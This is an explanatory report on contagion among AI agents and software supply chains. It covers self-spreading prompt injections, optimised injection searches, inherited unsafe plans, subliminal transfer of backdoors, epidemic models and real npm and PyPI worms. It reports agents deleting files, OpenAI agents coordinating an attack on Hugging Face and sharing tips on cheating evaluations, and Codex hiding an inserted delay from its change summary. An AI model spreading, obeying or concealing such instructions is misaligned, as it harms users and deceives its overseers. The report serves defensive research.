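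Rewording therefore had a different effect here than in AgentWorm's direct messages, where it weakened the instruction until agents ignored it. Rewording can also turn a cause into one that agents repeat more readily. This would hinder an attacker who wants a particular result, but a firm could still end up with agents working for a cause nobody chose.

The researchers also tried messages that requested a specific act, ranging from creating a text file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. These messages resemble self-replicating injections in that they include a request to be copied, but they rely on giving the agent plausible reasons. They spread at a fairly steady rate from agent to agent, since agents mostly copied them word for word. Agents that saved the message in the file loaded into the system prompt passed it on 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so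 only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it to the next agent.

A model that resists harmful causes may still carry out harmful acts. GPT-5.4 had resisted the AI-supremacy cause, but it was about as susceptible to requests for harmful acts as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first Sonnet agent in the chain, which had the message in its own settings, deleted it and warned its partner. The comparison favours models like Sonnet, because the search had mostly tuned its messages to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, a search for messages that would work on Sonnet also failed, even when the requested acts were harmless.

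Agents without a task were easier to infect than agents with one. The task helped mainly by distracting infected agents, which worked on their project files and didn't pass the message on. Agents were also more cautious with messages they identified as coming from a social network. On a local imitation of Moltbook, the search found no message that kept spreading through persuasion alone. The real Moltbook contained several attempts to spread such messages, but the researchers found no evidence that any had been very successful.

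Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Their messages took a lot of work to develop and often failed on other models, and a brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all of the spread. Attackers also tend to have easier options. In many of today's agent teams, taking over one agent gives access to the machine that all the agents share, so there is little reason to persuade the others.

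That could change as companies give specialised agents separate permissions, because passing an idea from agent to agent might then be the only way to reach the one that can make payments. The furniture firm's setup is already a little like this. Any stranger can write to its email assistant, but only the firm's own programs and staff can send work to its coding agent.

### Unsafe plans inherited as work in progress

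An agent can also adopt a harmful plan without anyone arguing for it, by taking over a task that has already gone wrong. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested this in September at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios, including software releases, cloud recovery and medical communication. In each one, the agent can look up facts showing that a certain action is forbidden, and can then take that action or a safe alternative.

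The researchers ran every scenario in three versions. In the normal version, the agent got a legitimate task. In the direct version, it got a request for the forbidden action. In the inherited version, it got a history in which an earlier agent had received the same request, looked up the facts and was about to take the forbidden action. The only new instruction was to continue. A run counted as harmful only if the new agent took the action, according to a log that the agent couldn't alter.

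| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm occurred in 0–5% of the normal tasks and in 40–95% of the runs with an unsafe history. The direct requests are a fairer comparison, because the normal tasks included no harmful requests. GLM-5.3 carried out a fifth of the harmful requests when they came directly, but more than half when they came as unfinished work. A model that a third-party service labelled GPT-5.5 showed a similar increase, from 21% to 53%, in a slightly different version of the test. Each scenario ran only once per version, so these percentages are rough, and Qwen's increase is a difference of one scenario.

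Shortened histories had much less effect. In 60 runs, DeepSeek never took the forbidden action, but it never completed the safe alternative either. GLM-5.3-Flash took the forbidden action in six of its 60 runs, and in all six the history ended with a complete tool call. This is possibly because models treat a fully specified next step as already decided but can more easily reconsider a half-finished argument.

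Wu and colleagues generated these histories with a version of Qwen modified to refuse less. They presented the histories as the agent's own earlier work, which may influence it more than a message from another agent would. No agent passed a plan on to another in these tests, so they don't show plans spreading through a chain of agents.

They do show that an agent's record on normal tasks is a poor guide to how it will treat a bad plan that someone else started. Agents may start such plans very rarely but still often enough to matter. If an agent starts one in every 10,000 tasks, and a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, the chance of at least one bad plan on a given day is about 63%. Twenty normal tasks are too few to measure a rate that low, because even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

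Agents have also shared plans outside such tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate case, OpenAI agents used a public wiki as a message board, which OpenAI acknowledged in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agents exchanged tips on the wiki about cheating in evaluations.

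### Mistakes that other agents take as fact

An ordinary mistake can spread even when every agent is trying to do its job. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K". The other agents respond sensibly to the wrong number: the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

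A person in the purchasing department might have questioned a tenfold jump, but Reid and colleagues expect agents to question each other less than people would. They also point out that a model's abilities are unexpectedly uneven. An agent can analyse a market expertly and still misread a simple chart, so readers can't tell from the quality of the rest of its report that it has made such a mistake.

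Repetition can make a mistake more convincing. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in one agent and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. When an agent heard the error from several neighbours, each repetition was another chance for the agent to adopt it. As an invented example, if hearing a claim once convinces an agent 20% of the time and each repetition works independently, hearing it from three neighbours convinces the agent about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). But all three neighbours may have got the claim from the same source. At the furniture firm, the customer record, a ticket and a weekly summary could all mention 100 desks because of one misread email, and the coding agent would see them as three separate sources.

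Errors can spread between agents even if no agent was confident to begin with. As more agents endorse a claim, the pressure on the others to agree grows. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and link it to models' tendency to be too agreeable.

### How much do teams of agents amplify errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, first published December 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, such as financial analysis and fixing software. It reports that teams without any checking amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator that checked the work.

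These figures estimate, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. A single agent failed 53% of the tasks on average, so no team could fail 17 times as often. By the paper's own measure of failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Overall, the unchecked teams failed 63% of the tasks on average and the centrally checked teams failed 54%, almost the same as a single agent.

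The agents in the unchecked teams also never read each other's work, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. The high failure rate therefore shows what happens when nobody corrects mistakes, but it is little evidence of how mistakes spread. Teams whose agents debated their answers with each other failed 52% of the tasks. On these tasks, messages between agents seem to have corrected about as many mistakes as they spread.

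Kim, Gu and colleagues also counted how often different kinds of error occurred.

| Kind of error | No checking | Agents check each other | Central checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory claims | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Missing information | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

A central checker helps because it reviews every agent's work before it goes into the final answer. If one agent reports 10 desks and another reports 100, only the checker has both figures and can notice the conflict. Checking reduced missing information by about two-thirds but numerical errors by only about a fifth, perhaps because a checker can often spot an omission by comparing reports but may have to redo a calculation to find a rounding error.

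*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes a simple model of this effect. Suppose each of n agents does a separate part of a job and gets it wrong with probability p, and one wrong part spoils the whole. If a checker catches and corrects a share d of the errors, the chance that the job fails is

1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]ⁿ.

If four agents are each wrong 5% of the time, the job fails 18.5% of the time without a checker. A checker that catches three-quarters of the errors lowers this to 4.9%, about the same as one agent's error rate on its part.

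The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the checker is equally likely to catch each one, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model. The checker also needs something to compare the work with. In Reid and colleagues' example, the forecast contains a consistent plan for 105,000 units, so a checker would have to look at the original chart to find the mistake.

More checking doesn't always reduce errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues' fourth kind of team combined a central coordinator with direct messages between agents. Misunderstandings between them rose to 12.4%, and numerical errors were more common than with no checking, because rounding errors passed from one agent to another.

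### Influence that nobody can see in the message

A person reading the agents' messages could in principle notice a campaign for whales, a forbidden plan or an order for 100 desks. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a weaker influence that leaves no such sign. Models form odd associations between unrelated things, so a preference for a certain number can make a model slightly more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. The researchers gave the first of six agents a preference for such a number, let the agents talk in a chain, and discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

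The later agents still named the animal more often, although the effect weakened with each agent down the chain. Conversations about random numbers also changed the agents' answers, so they are the right baseline. Compared with that baseline, the effect was clear for nearly all of the ten animals among the first three agents, but for only three by the sixth agent.

The effect on truthfulness, which matters more, was tiny. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues used numbers chosen to make the first agent either less or more truthful. The third agent answered 73.8% of a set of factual questions correctly in the first case and 74.2% in the second. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy more than the choice of numbers did. The original subtitle of *Thought Virus* referred to "viral misalignment", but the conference version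 refers to "subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

The experiments used small models from 2024. The associations differ from model to model, so the effect should mostly disappear in a chain of agents running on different models.

A related effect, called subliminal learning, can occur in distillation, where one model trains on text that another wrote. The new model can pick up the older one's traits even if the text has nothing to do with them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer traits beyond simple preferences, including a tendency to hack in a test environment and a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). Distillation could therefore cause common-cause failures by giving many models the same hidden flaw.

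But the transfer is unreliable. *Beyond Owls* found it sensitive to the exact set-up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), whose title refers to a low-compute method of further training, found that small changes to the surrounding text could greatly alter the strength of the effect. In one test, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the standard formatting that marks who is speaking in a chat.

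## When does a spreading instruction die out, and when does it grow?

An instruction can fail to pass on most of the time and still spread widely, if each affected agent reaches enough others. Epidemiologists describe this balance with the reproduction number, R. For agents, it is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects before someone cleans or isolates it. In the simplest case,

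R = c × p,

where c is the number of agents it contacts in that time, and p is the chance that a contact leads the other agent to adopt the instruction and pass it on. If R is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last on average, and the chain dies out. If R is above 1, the number of cases tends to grow until few unaffected agents are left.

### Three days or eight

Suppose p is 2% and an affected agent writes to ten new agents a day. If its owner finds the problem after three days, the agent has written to 30 others, and R is 30 × 0.02, or 0.6. The first agent affects 0.6 others on average, those affect another 0.36, and so on. The whole chain averages 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 agents, including the first.

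If the owner takes eight days to find the problem, the agent makes 80 contacts and R is 1.6. The tenth generation then has about 110 new cases on average (1.6¹⁰). The outbreak tends to grow when each agent makes more than 1/p contacts, which here is 50. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same rule for their chains of agents. Halving p from 2% to 1% would lower R to 0.8, so a defence that fails half the time can be enough to stop an outbreak. Finding the problem in four days instead of eight would lower R by the same amount.

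These are averages, and chance matters a lot at the start. If each agent has 80 independent contacts, each with a 2% chance of spreading the instruction, R is 1.6, but about 35% of chains still die out, mostly because the first few agents happen not to pass it on. A single attack that dies out is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

Two groups of agents can also each have an R below 1 and still sustain an outbreak together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. An affected agent in a well-networked group affects, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. An affected agent in the isolated group affects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the well-networked group. The instruction would die out in either group alone. When the groups are connected, growth per generation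 settles at a factor of about 1.09 (the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two table of these numbers), so cases double roughly every eight generations. Two firms could therefore each test their own agents and correctly find that an instruction dies out, but the same instruction could spread once their agents start to exchange files.

### Why hubs matter

An average number of contacts can be very misleading when a few programs have far more links than the rest. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, worked out the threshold for a random network, where each program has a given number of links but chance decides where they lead. If k is the number of links and E[·] is the average over all programs, a large outbreak is possible only if the chance of transmission along a link exceeds

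E[k] / (E[k²] − E[k]).

If every program has six links, the threshold is 6/(36 − 6), or 20%. The instruction arrives by one link and can leave by the other five, so to grow it has to cross more than one of those five on average. If instead 99% of programs have four links and 1% have 200, the average is still almost six, but the threshold falls to about 1.5%.

The threshold falls so far because the hubs, though only 1% of the programs, have about a third of the link ends. An instruction that crosses a random link therefore reaches a hub about a third of the time, and from a hub it can spread along 199 other links. Averaged over all the programs it might reach, it has about 69 links onward instead of five, so the threshold is 1/69, or about 1.5%.

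For the same reason, defenders should protect the hubs first. If nothing could pass through the hubs in this example, the threshold would rise from 1.5% to about 50%. Even cutting each hub from 200 links to 20 would raise it to about 27%. Protecting as many randomly chosen programs as there are hubs would barely change the threshold. With a 5% chance of transmission, a defender who chose at random would have to protect about 71% of all programs to stop the growth.

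*Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) reviews results for networks in which the number of links per node follows a power law, so very large hubs are rare but not negligible. If the tail of this distribution is heavy enough, the threshold tends to zero as the network grows. A real network of this kind is finite, so its threshold would be low but not zero.

All of this assumes that a hub is as likely as any other program to transmit the instruction along each of its links. Newman shows that if the chance of transmission per link falls in inverse proportion to the number of links, no large outbreak is possible, however many hubs there are. An email assistant that writes to one of its 200 correspondents at a time may roughly fit this case, but a popular package or skill doesn't, because everyone who installs it gets the same text.

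On a forum where every agent reads every post, every agent is a hub. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examines the security of trading systems built on language models, points out that making each hop ten times less likely to succeed achieves nothing if a post reaches ten times as many agents. It estimates that an instruction would grow on such a forum once there were more than ten agents, even with the most resistant model it considered. But it takes p from the success rates of ordinary prompt injections, and a model that obeys an injection doesn't necessarily pass it on, so the number of agents needed is probably higher.

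### An outbreak among thirty assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring a reproduction number. In its largest simulations, 30 imaginary people each had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't message each other, so an instruction could spread only when one person's assistant wrote a file and another's read it. Three files contained the injection at the start. The researchers ran four models on three such networks for up to 60 time steps.

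| Model | R, assistants affected by step 15 | R, assistants affected in steps 16–30 | Share of assistants affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0.9 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90–100% |

R fell mainly because unaffected assistants ran out. The early figures are rough, since each depends on only 19 to 30 cases. Kimi's early figure includes one assistant that affected 19 others, and would be about 1.4 without it. The attacker also ran an outside service that aided the attack by restoring the full text in files that affected assistants sent to it. A script set which assistants read whose files, so the same models would have produced a different R in a different workplace.

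Just over half of the affected assistants affected nobody else, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders each had the most readers in their run, but they don't seem to have been more susceptible. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others were eventually affected. In one run, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 cases.

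This supports protecting hubs. However, the same researchers ran 36 smaller simulations, with 3 to 12 assistants each, and found that no measure of the network's structure predicted how far the instruction spread across the four models. Groups that small may have no real hubs. For a team the size of the furniture firm's, which file contains the instruction may matter more than the network's structure.

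### Can people respond in time?

R determines whether an outbreak grows, and the time per hop determines how fast. With an R of 1.6, new cases double about every one and a half hops, which is a day and a half if each hop takes a day, or 90 seconds if each takes a minute.

Computer worms have spread at very different speeds. The Morris worm of November 1988 took hours to spread across the early internet, and system administrators at American universities analyzed it and circulated fixes while it was still active. SQL Slammer, in January 2003, spread too fast for such a response. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In their announcement, Moore and colleagues reported at least 75,000 victims.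 At the initial rate, going from one machine to 75,000 takes a little over two minutes.

CAIDA, an internet research centre, compared Slammer with Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001 and doubled every 37 minutes. At a constant rate, Code Red would take about 11 hours to grow from one machine to that size, long enough for people to notice and respond. Slammer reached its full scanning rate in about three minutes, then slowed because parts of the network ran out of bandwidth. Only owners who had already installed the fix were safe, and Moore and colleagues later concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that human response was ineffective.

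Agents could be nearly as fast in the right conditions. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm tests, an agent received the injection, saved it and sent it to a third agent in just under two minutes. If every hop took two minutes and R were 1.6, cases would double about every three minutes, much slower than Slammer but about twelve times as fast as Code Red. However, the third agent happened to join the chat at the right moment. In the file-sharing simulations, the typical gap between one case and the next was ten time steps, mostly because of how often the script gave each assistant something to do.

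So the speed probably depends less on the model than on whether agents read new text without being asked. An outbreak could pass through the furniture firm's email assistant at night if the assistant reads each message as it arrives, but only during office hours if it reads mail only when an employee asks for a summary.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula treats p as a constant, but an instruction can change as agents copy it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* includes a version of the attack without the outside service, in which assistants had to reproduce the instruction from memory. The assistants left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, though few files got that far. If perfect copying gave an R of 2, these omissions would reduce it to about 1.4 and then 0.7, so an outbreak that grew at first would soon shrink. Changes can also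 help an instruction spread, because the versions that spread best leave the most copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence of this adaptation in longer chains.

An average p is also a poor guide when many agents run on the same model. Suppose half of the injections an attacker might write have a p of 4% on that model and the other half never work. With 40 contacts, the first half have an R of 1.6 and the rest have an R of zero. The average R is 0.8, which looks safe, but the attacker needs only one injection that works. With a mixture of models, an injection is more likely to work on some agents and fail on others, which keeps its R closer to the average.

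Attackers can also search for a better injection, so a measured p isn't an upper limit. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a search that took 109 test runs and $1.71 in model calls to find an injection that spread reliably on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the search took 4,002 runs and about $199. The search on Grok 4.6 was stopped after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. The paper predicts that a longer search would have succeeded, but it didn't test this.

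Infection can also change how many contacts an agent has. People with flu tend to stay at home, whereas an injection can tell an agent to write to more agents than usual. Agents may also have links that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing agents and showed that in one, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a default network. They supplied the address themselves, so this shows only that a path existed. But agents do sometimes find such paths. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 1,200 participants on the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents used during the attack on Hugging Face. A map of the intended links would not have shown any of those contacts.

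Repeated contact with the same agent adds less than the formula suggests. In the AgentWorm tests, 48% of first attempts on GLM-5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 86% of the time, but the actual figure was 56%. The other four models also gained less than independence would predict. An agent that resists once is apparently more likely to resist again, at least when the wording hardly changes. In the file-sharing simulations, one GPT-5.6 Luna assistant read six infected versions of files without adopting the instruction. It is therefore safer to define c as the number of different agents contacted than as the number of messages sent.

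An agent's contacts don't end when its owner cleans it, although the definition of R implies that they do, because its files can still affect readers. In the simulations, one file was still affecting new assistants 41 time steps after its author wrote it. Newman's model also assumes that recovery brings immunity, but cleaning an agent doesn't make it immune.

Patching gives agents something like immunity. If R is 1.6, making 37.5% of agents immune is enough to bring it down to 1, as long as they are a random sample. The share needed is 1 − 1/R, so an R of 4 would require 75%. Model providers can update a hosted model for every customer at once, whereas Microsoft in 2003 had to wait for each owner to install a fix. But the update wouldn't remove instructions that agents had already saved.

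### Which numbers are known?

Zhang and colleagues tried to project their laboratory results onto a population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that in each "cycle", every agent meets five others and owners clean 5% of affected agents. In that case, 95% to 97% of agents end up infected, depending on the model. If owners clean half of the affected agents each cycle, 37% to 58% end up infected. If each agent also meets only one other per cycle, the outbreak dies out, assuming the average success rate.

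Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning up more often can't by itself prevent widespread infection. That is true if agents have two or more contacts per cycle, but nobody knows how many contacts real agents have. At the same average success rate, the projected share of agents infected ranges from nearly all to none, depending on two numbers the researchers had to assume. A cycle also has no fixed length, so we can't tell from the projection whether an outbreak would take an afternoon or a year.

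| Quantity | In laboratories | In deployed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adopting an instruction | Measured, from near zero to near 100% depending on the model and the attack | Unknown |
| Chance of passing it on | Measured over as many as ten hops | Unknown |
| Number of contacts | Chosen by the researchers | Partial maps of a few agent networks |
| Time per hop | A few minutes in a test chat, otherwise mostly counted in rounds | Unknown |
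| Time until clean-up | Assumed | Unknown |
| Share of agents with the same weakness | Usually all agents run one model | Unknown |

Wu and colleagues list contact rates, recovery rates and R among the quantities that still need to be measured in experiments on whole groups of agents. They warn against estimating R from single-step tests, including their own.

The absence of a known outbreak is some evidence about R. Papadopoulos and colleagues found unsuccessful attempts on Moltbook. If these had been five independent attempts, each with an R of 1.6, there would have been only about a 0.5% chance of all five dying out. The attempts so far therefore probably had an R below 1 on that network. We can infer little from this about a better-prepared attack, or about agents that read each other's files at work.

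A firm can measure part of c from its own logs. The furniture firm's logs could show how many agents read each customer note or ticket, but not how many coding agents at other companies read its package description, through which an instruction would leave the firm.

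## What have real attacks on the software supply chain shown?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a package, update, plug-in or service they already trust. Worms have spread this way through package registries since September 2025. Real figures exist, at least for these worms, for the time per hop and the time until clean-up.

Attackers who target the software supply chain usually steal the credentials that developers use to publish packages. Most of these attacks don't spread through a model, even when they hit AI companies. LiteLLM was attacked through stolen credentials too, and the case matters mainly because so many AI programs contain the library. An attack spreads through a model only when an agent reads some text and acts on it, and nearly all the evidence for that comes from researchers' tests.

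### Shai-Hulud

Npm is the largest registry of JavaScript packages. Developers who publish there often keep a token, a secret string that works like a password, on their computers. The Shai-Hulud worm spreads by stealing these tokens. When someone installs an infected package, a script in it runs automatically and searches the computer for credentials. If the script finds an npm token, the worm adds itself to the other packages that the token's owner can publish and releases them as new versions.

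The furniture firm's coding agent could spread this worm just by installing an infected package on a computer that holds the firm's npm token, even if the agent's model made no mistake.

Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected npm packages on 16 September 2025, including several from CrowdStrike. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number at over 500 in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). In *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, Hicks (2025) describes a second wave in November, which hit hundreds of packages according to BeyondMachines. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked the waves of spring 2026, most of which are called Mini Shai-Hulud.

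| Wave | Packages affected | Details |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 500 | The first Shai-Hulud |
| November 2025 | Hundreds | Included packages from Zapier and Postman |
| 29 April 2026 | 4 | SAP packages with about 570,000 downloads a week |
| 11 May 2026 | 169 | Began with 42 TanStack packages in six minutes |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 | Took about an hour |
| 1 June 2026 | At least 32 | Red Hat packages with about 80,000 downloads a week |
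| 4 August 2026 | 444 | ChainDrop, in under four hours |
| September 2026 | 4 releases | Reused code that researchers already knew |
| 8 October 2026 | 1 | Tensorlake |

The waves of attacks have become more frequent but not steadily larger. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, argues that such attacks, new in 2025, have become ordinary. One reason is that someone published the worm's full source code on 12 May, so later attackers didn't have to write their own. Old code can also still get through. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that npm's malware scanning missed the September releases, which used a version of the worm that nobody had seen for 111 days.

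Quick detection doesn't always stop an attack from spreading. Linsley (2026), in *Postmortem*, describes how the May attack began at TanStack, which makes tools for building websites. The attacker abused the project's automated build system to get temporary permission to publish, without stealing an npm token. An outside researcher noticed within 20 minutes, but by the end of the day the worm had reached 127 packages beyond TanStack's 42, including the official JavaScript package of the AI company Mistral. The worm used stolen credentials to spread to these other packages.

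The latest case is small, involving one infected version of a package from Tensorlake, which makes tools for AI developers. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported it on 8 October. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) says the malicious code can republish other packages. Cross's *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (2026) reports that the code looked for Claude settings and cloud credentials, and that npm has since removed the infected version.

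### How fast ChainDrop spread

The ChainDrop wave has the most detailed timeline, published by the security firm StepSecurity in *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026). An attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer behind keyv, a popular package for storing data temporarily, and released an infected version at 09:35 UTC on 4 August. An infected package from a different publisher appeared about three minutes later. The first public alarm came 43 minutes after the keyv release, and the npm registry began to remove packages after 64 minutes. StepSecurity was still recording new infected versions at 13:20, and two infected versions were still the latest versions of their packages at 18:10.

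If the worm's first hop started from keyv, it was nearly as quick as the two-minute hop in the AgentWorm tests. A worm can therefore spread quickly without models that read messages. Automated build systems install new packages at all hours, with no need for a human request.

The number of packages makes the worm look more contagious than it was. The attacker released 11 of the 444 infected packages through the developer's own projects, and the worm released the other 433. But 335 of those belonged to four namespaces (groups of packages under one owner's name), and one stolen credential may have been enough for each namespace. The number of publishers is closer to what a reproduction number should count. Eight namespaces besides the original developer's had infected packages by 10:39, when removals began, and about six more had them by 13:20. Removing packages may have slowed the worm, although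 it could still use tokens it had already stolen.

Counts of infected versions are even less useful, because the worm re-released dozens of old versions of some packages. StepSecurity counted 2,212, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported over 1,300 two days later. Download figures are also easy to misread. Keyv's total of about 154 million downloads a week includes every version, and a program set to accept only version 5 would not have installed the infected version 6.0.0.

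The worm also made cleaning up dangerous. On some computers it left a program that monitored a stolen GitHub token and did damage if the owner revoked it. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, points out that victims normally revoke stolen tokens first. The May worm had a similar trap, which deleted the user's home directory. Victims had to find and remove the monitoring program before revoking the token, and the attacker could use the token in the meantime.

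ChainDrop also involved AI tools, but it did not need a model to spread. According to Microsoft, the worm used stolen GitHub credentials to add settings for Claude and Visual Studio Code to other people's projects, so that using either tool on the project could start the worm again. Those settings run a program directly, without a model reading them and deciding what to do, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped the worm.

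By July, GitHub, which owns npm, had announced that version 12 of npm's software would stop running install scripts by default, and had made its update service wait three days before proposing a new release. ChainDrop still used install scripts in August, presumably because many people hadn't upgraded. A three-day wait would have protected most users from both ChainDrop and the TanStack wave, but it works only if someone else finds the malware in that time.

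### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an access library, like the one inside each of the furniture firm's assistants. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

The attackers seem to have got in through a security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* to a compromised version of Trivy, a scanner that checked LiteLLM's code for weaknesses before each release. All steps in the release process shared one environment, so the scanner could read the credentials for publishing on PyPI.

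Accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI blocked them. Integrity360, a security company, says PyPI blocked them at 13:38, almost three hours after the first release. It also says the research firm FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. A firm checking its own exposure would be safer using the more cautious window in LiteLLM's advice, which runs until 16:00.

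FutureSearch found the malware because a mistake in it crashed one of the firm's computers. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Anyone who installed LiteLLM during the attack without specifying a version could have received the malicious code. People who installed an agent framework or MCP server that depends on LiteLLM could have received it too, even if they had never heard of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's hosted service, its official Docker image, and programs that stayed on an older version were safe. The maintainers list what the code searched for, but this doesn't establish how much the attackers obtained.

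This was a common-cause failure in a layer that few customers think about. If the furniture firm had bought models from two providers but reached both through LiteLLM, one malicious update could have stolen both keys. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of computers managed together. The code was ordinary malware and would have worked equally well in a library unrelated to AI.

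### Agents that trust guidance files

Coding agents often read files that people write for them. An llms.txt file describes a website's contents for AI systems and lists where to find its documentation. An AGENTS.md file contains instructions for coding agents working on a particular software project.

The security researcher Alon Hertz checked 6,214 websites of large companies and defence contractors and found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer versions of them. According to Mugglehead, 120 of the files, each on a different site, mentioned at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. This can happen when a project closes or changes its name, or when AI-written documentation contains a wrong name. Whoever registers the name controls what an agent finds there.

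To see whether agents would use such names, the researchers registered a handful and put packages under them that contacted the researchers' server when run. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that the first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and that a few dozen followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* names three of the agents involved.

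These few dozen installations are good evidence that agents inside real companies install software because an llms.txt file mentions it, but we can't tell how often they do without knowing how many agents read these files. webhosting.today (2026) notes that AI crawlers rarely request llms.txt files and that Google says no AI system formally uses them. However, an attacker needs only a few agents to open the file when looking for documentation.

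The files contained no malicious instructions, so a filter for prompt injection would not have flagged them. The agents were following documentation that was wrong or out of date. Websites have had a similar problem with code they load from elsewhere. In June 2024, polyfill.io began serving malicious code to more than 100,000 websites that loaded code from it.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test on OpenAI's Codex. A malicious package that the project depended on wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave this out of its summary of the changes. The attacker could already run code on the victim's computer, which limits how much the file adds to the attack. The main advantage for the attacker is that the agent makes the change as part of its normal work and the reviewer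 gets a misleading summary.

Both of these were researchers' demonstrations, and there seems to be no public report of criminals using either method.

### Nx: malware that used its victims' AI tools

In August 2025, criminals used AI tools in an attack on Nx, a popular program for building JavaScript software. They stole a publishing token and released malicious versions of Nx, which stayed on npm for several hours. When someone installed one, a script looked for credentials and checked whether the computer had command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it did, the script prompted those tools to search for files worth stealing.

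The script posted what it found to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian, a security firm, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,346 of these repositories.

The AI tools may have saved the attackers some programming, because a short request in English can replace a long list of places to look. They were not very dependable, since some refused the request. More importantly, the attackers' script was already running on each victim's computer and gave the request directly to the AI tool, so no instruction passed from one model to another.

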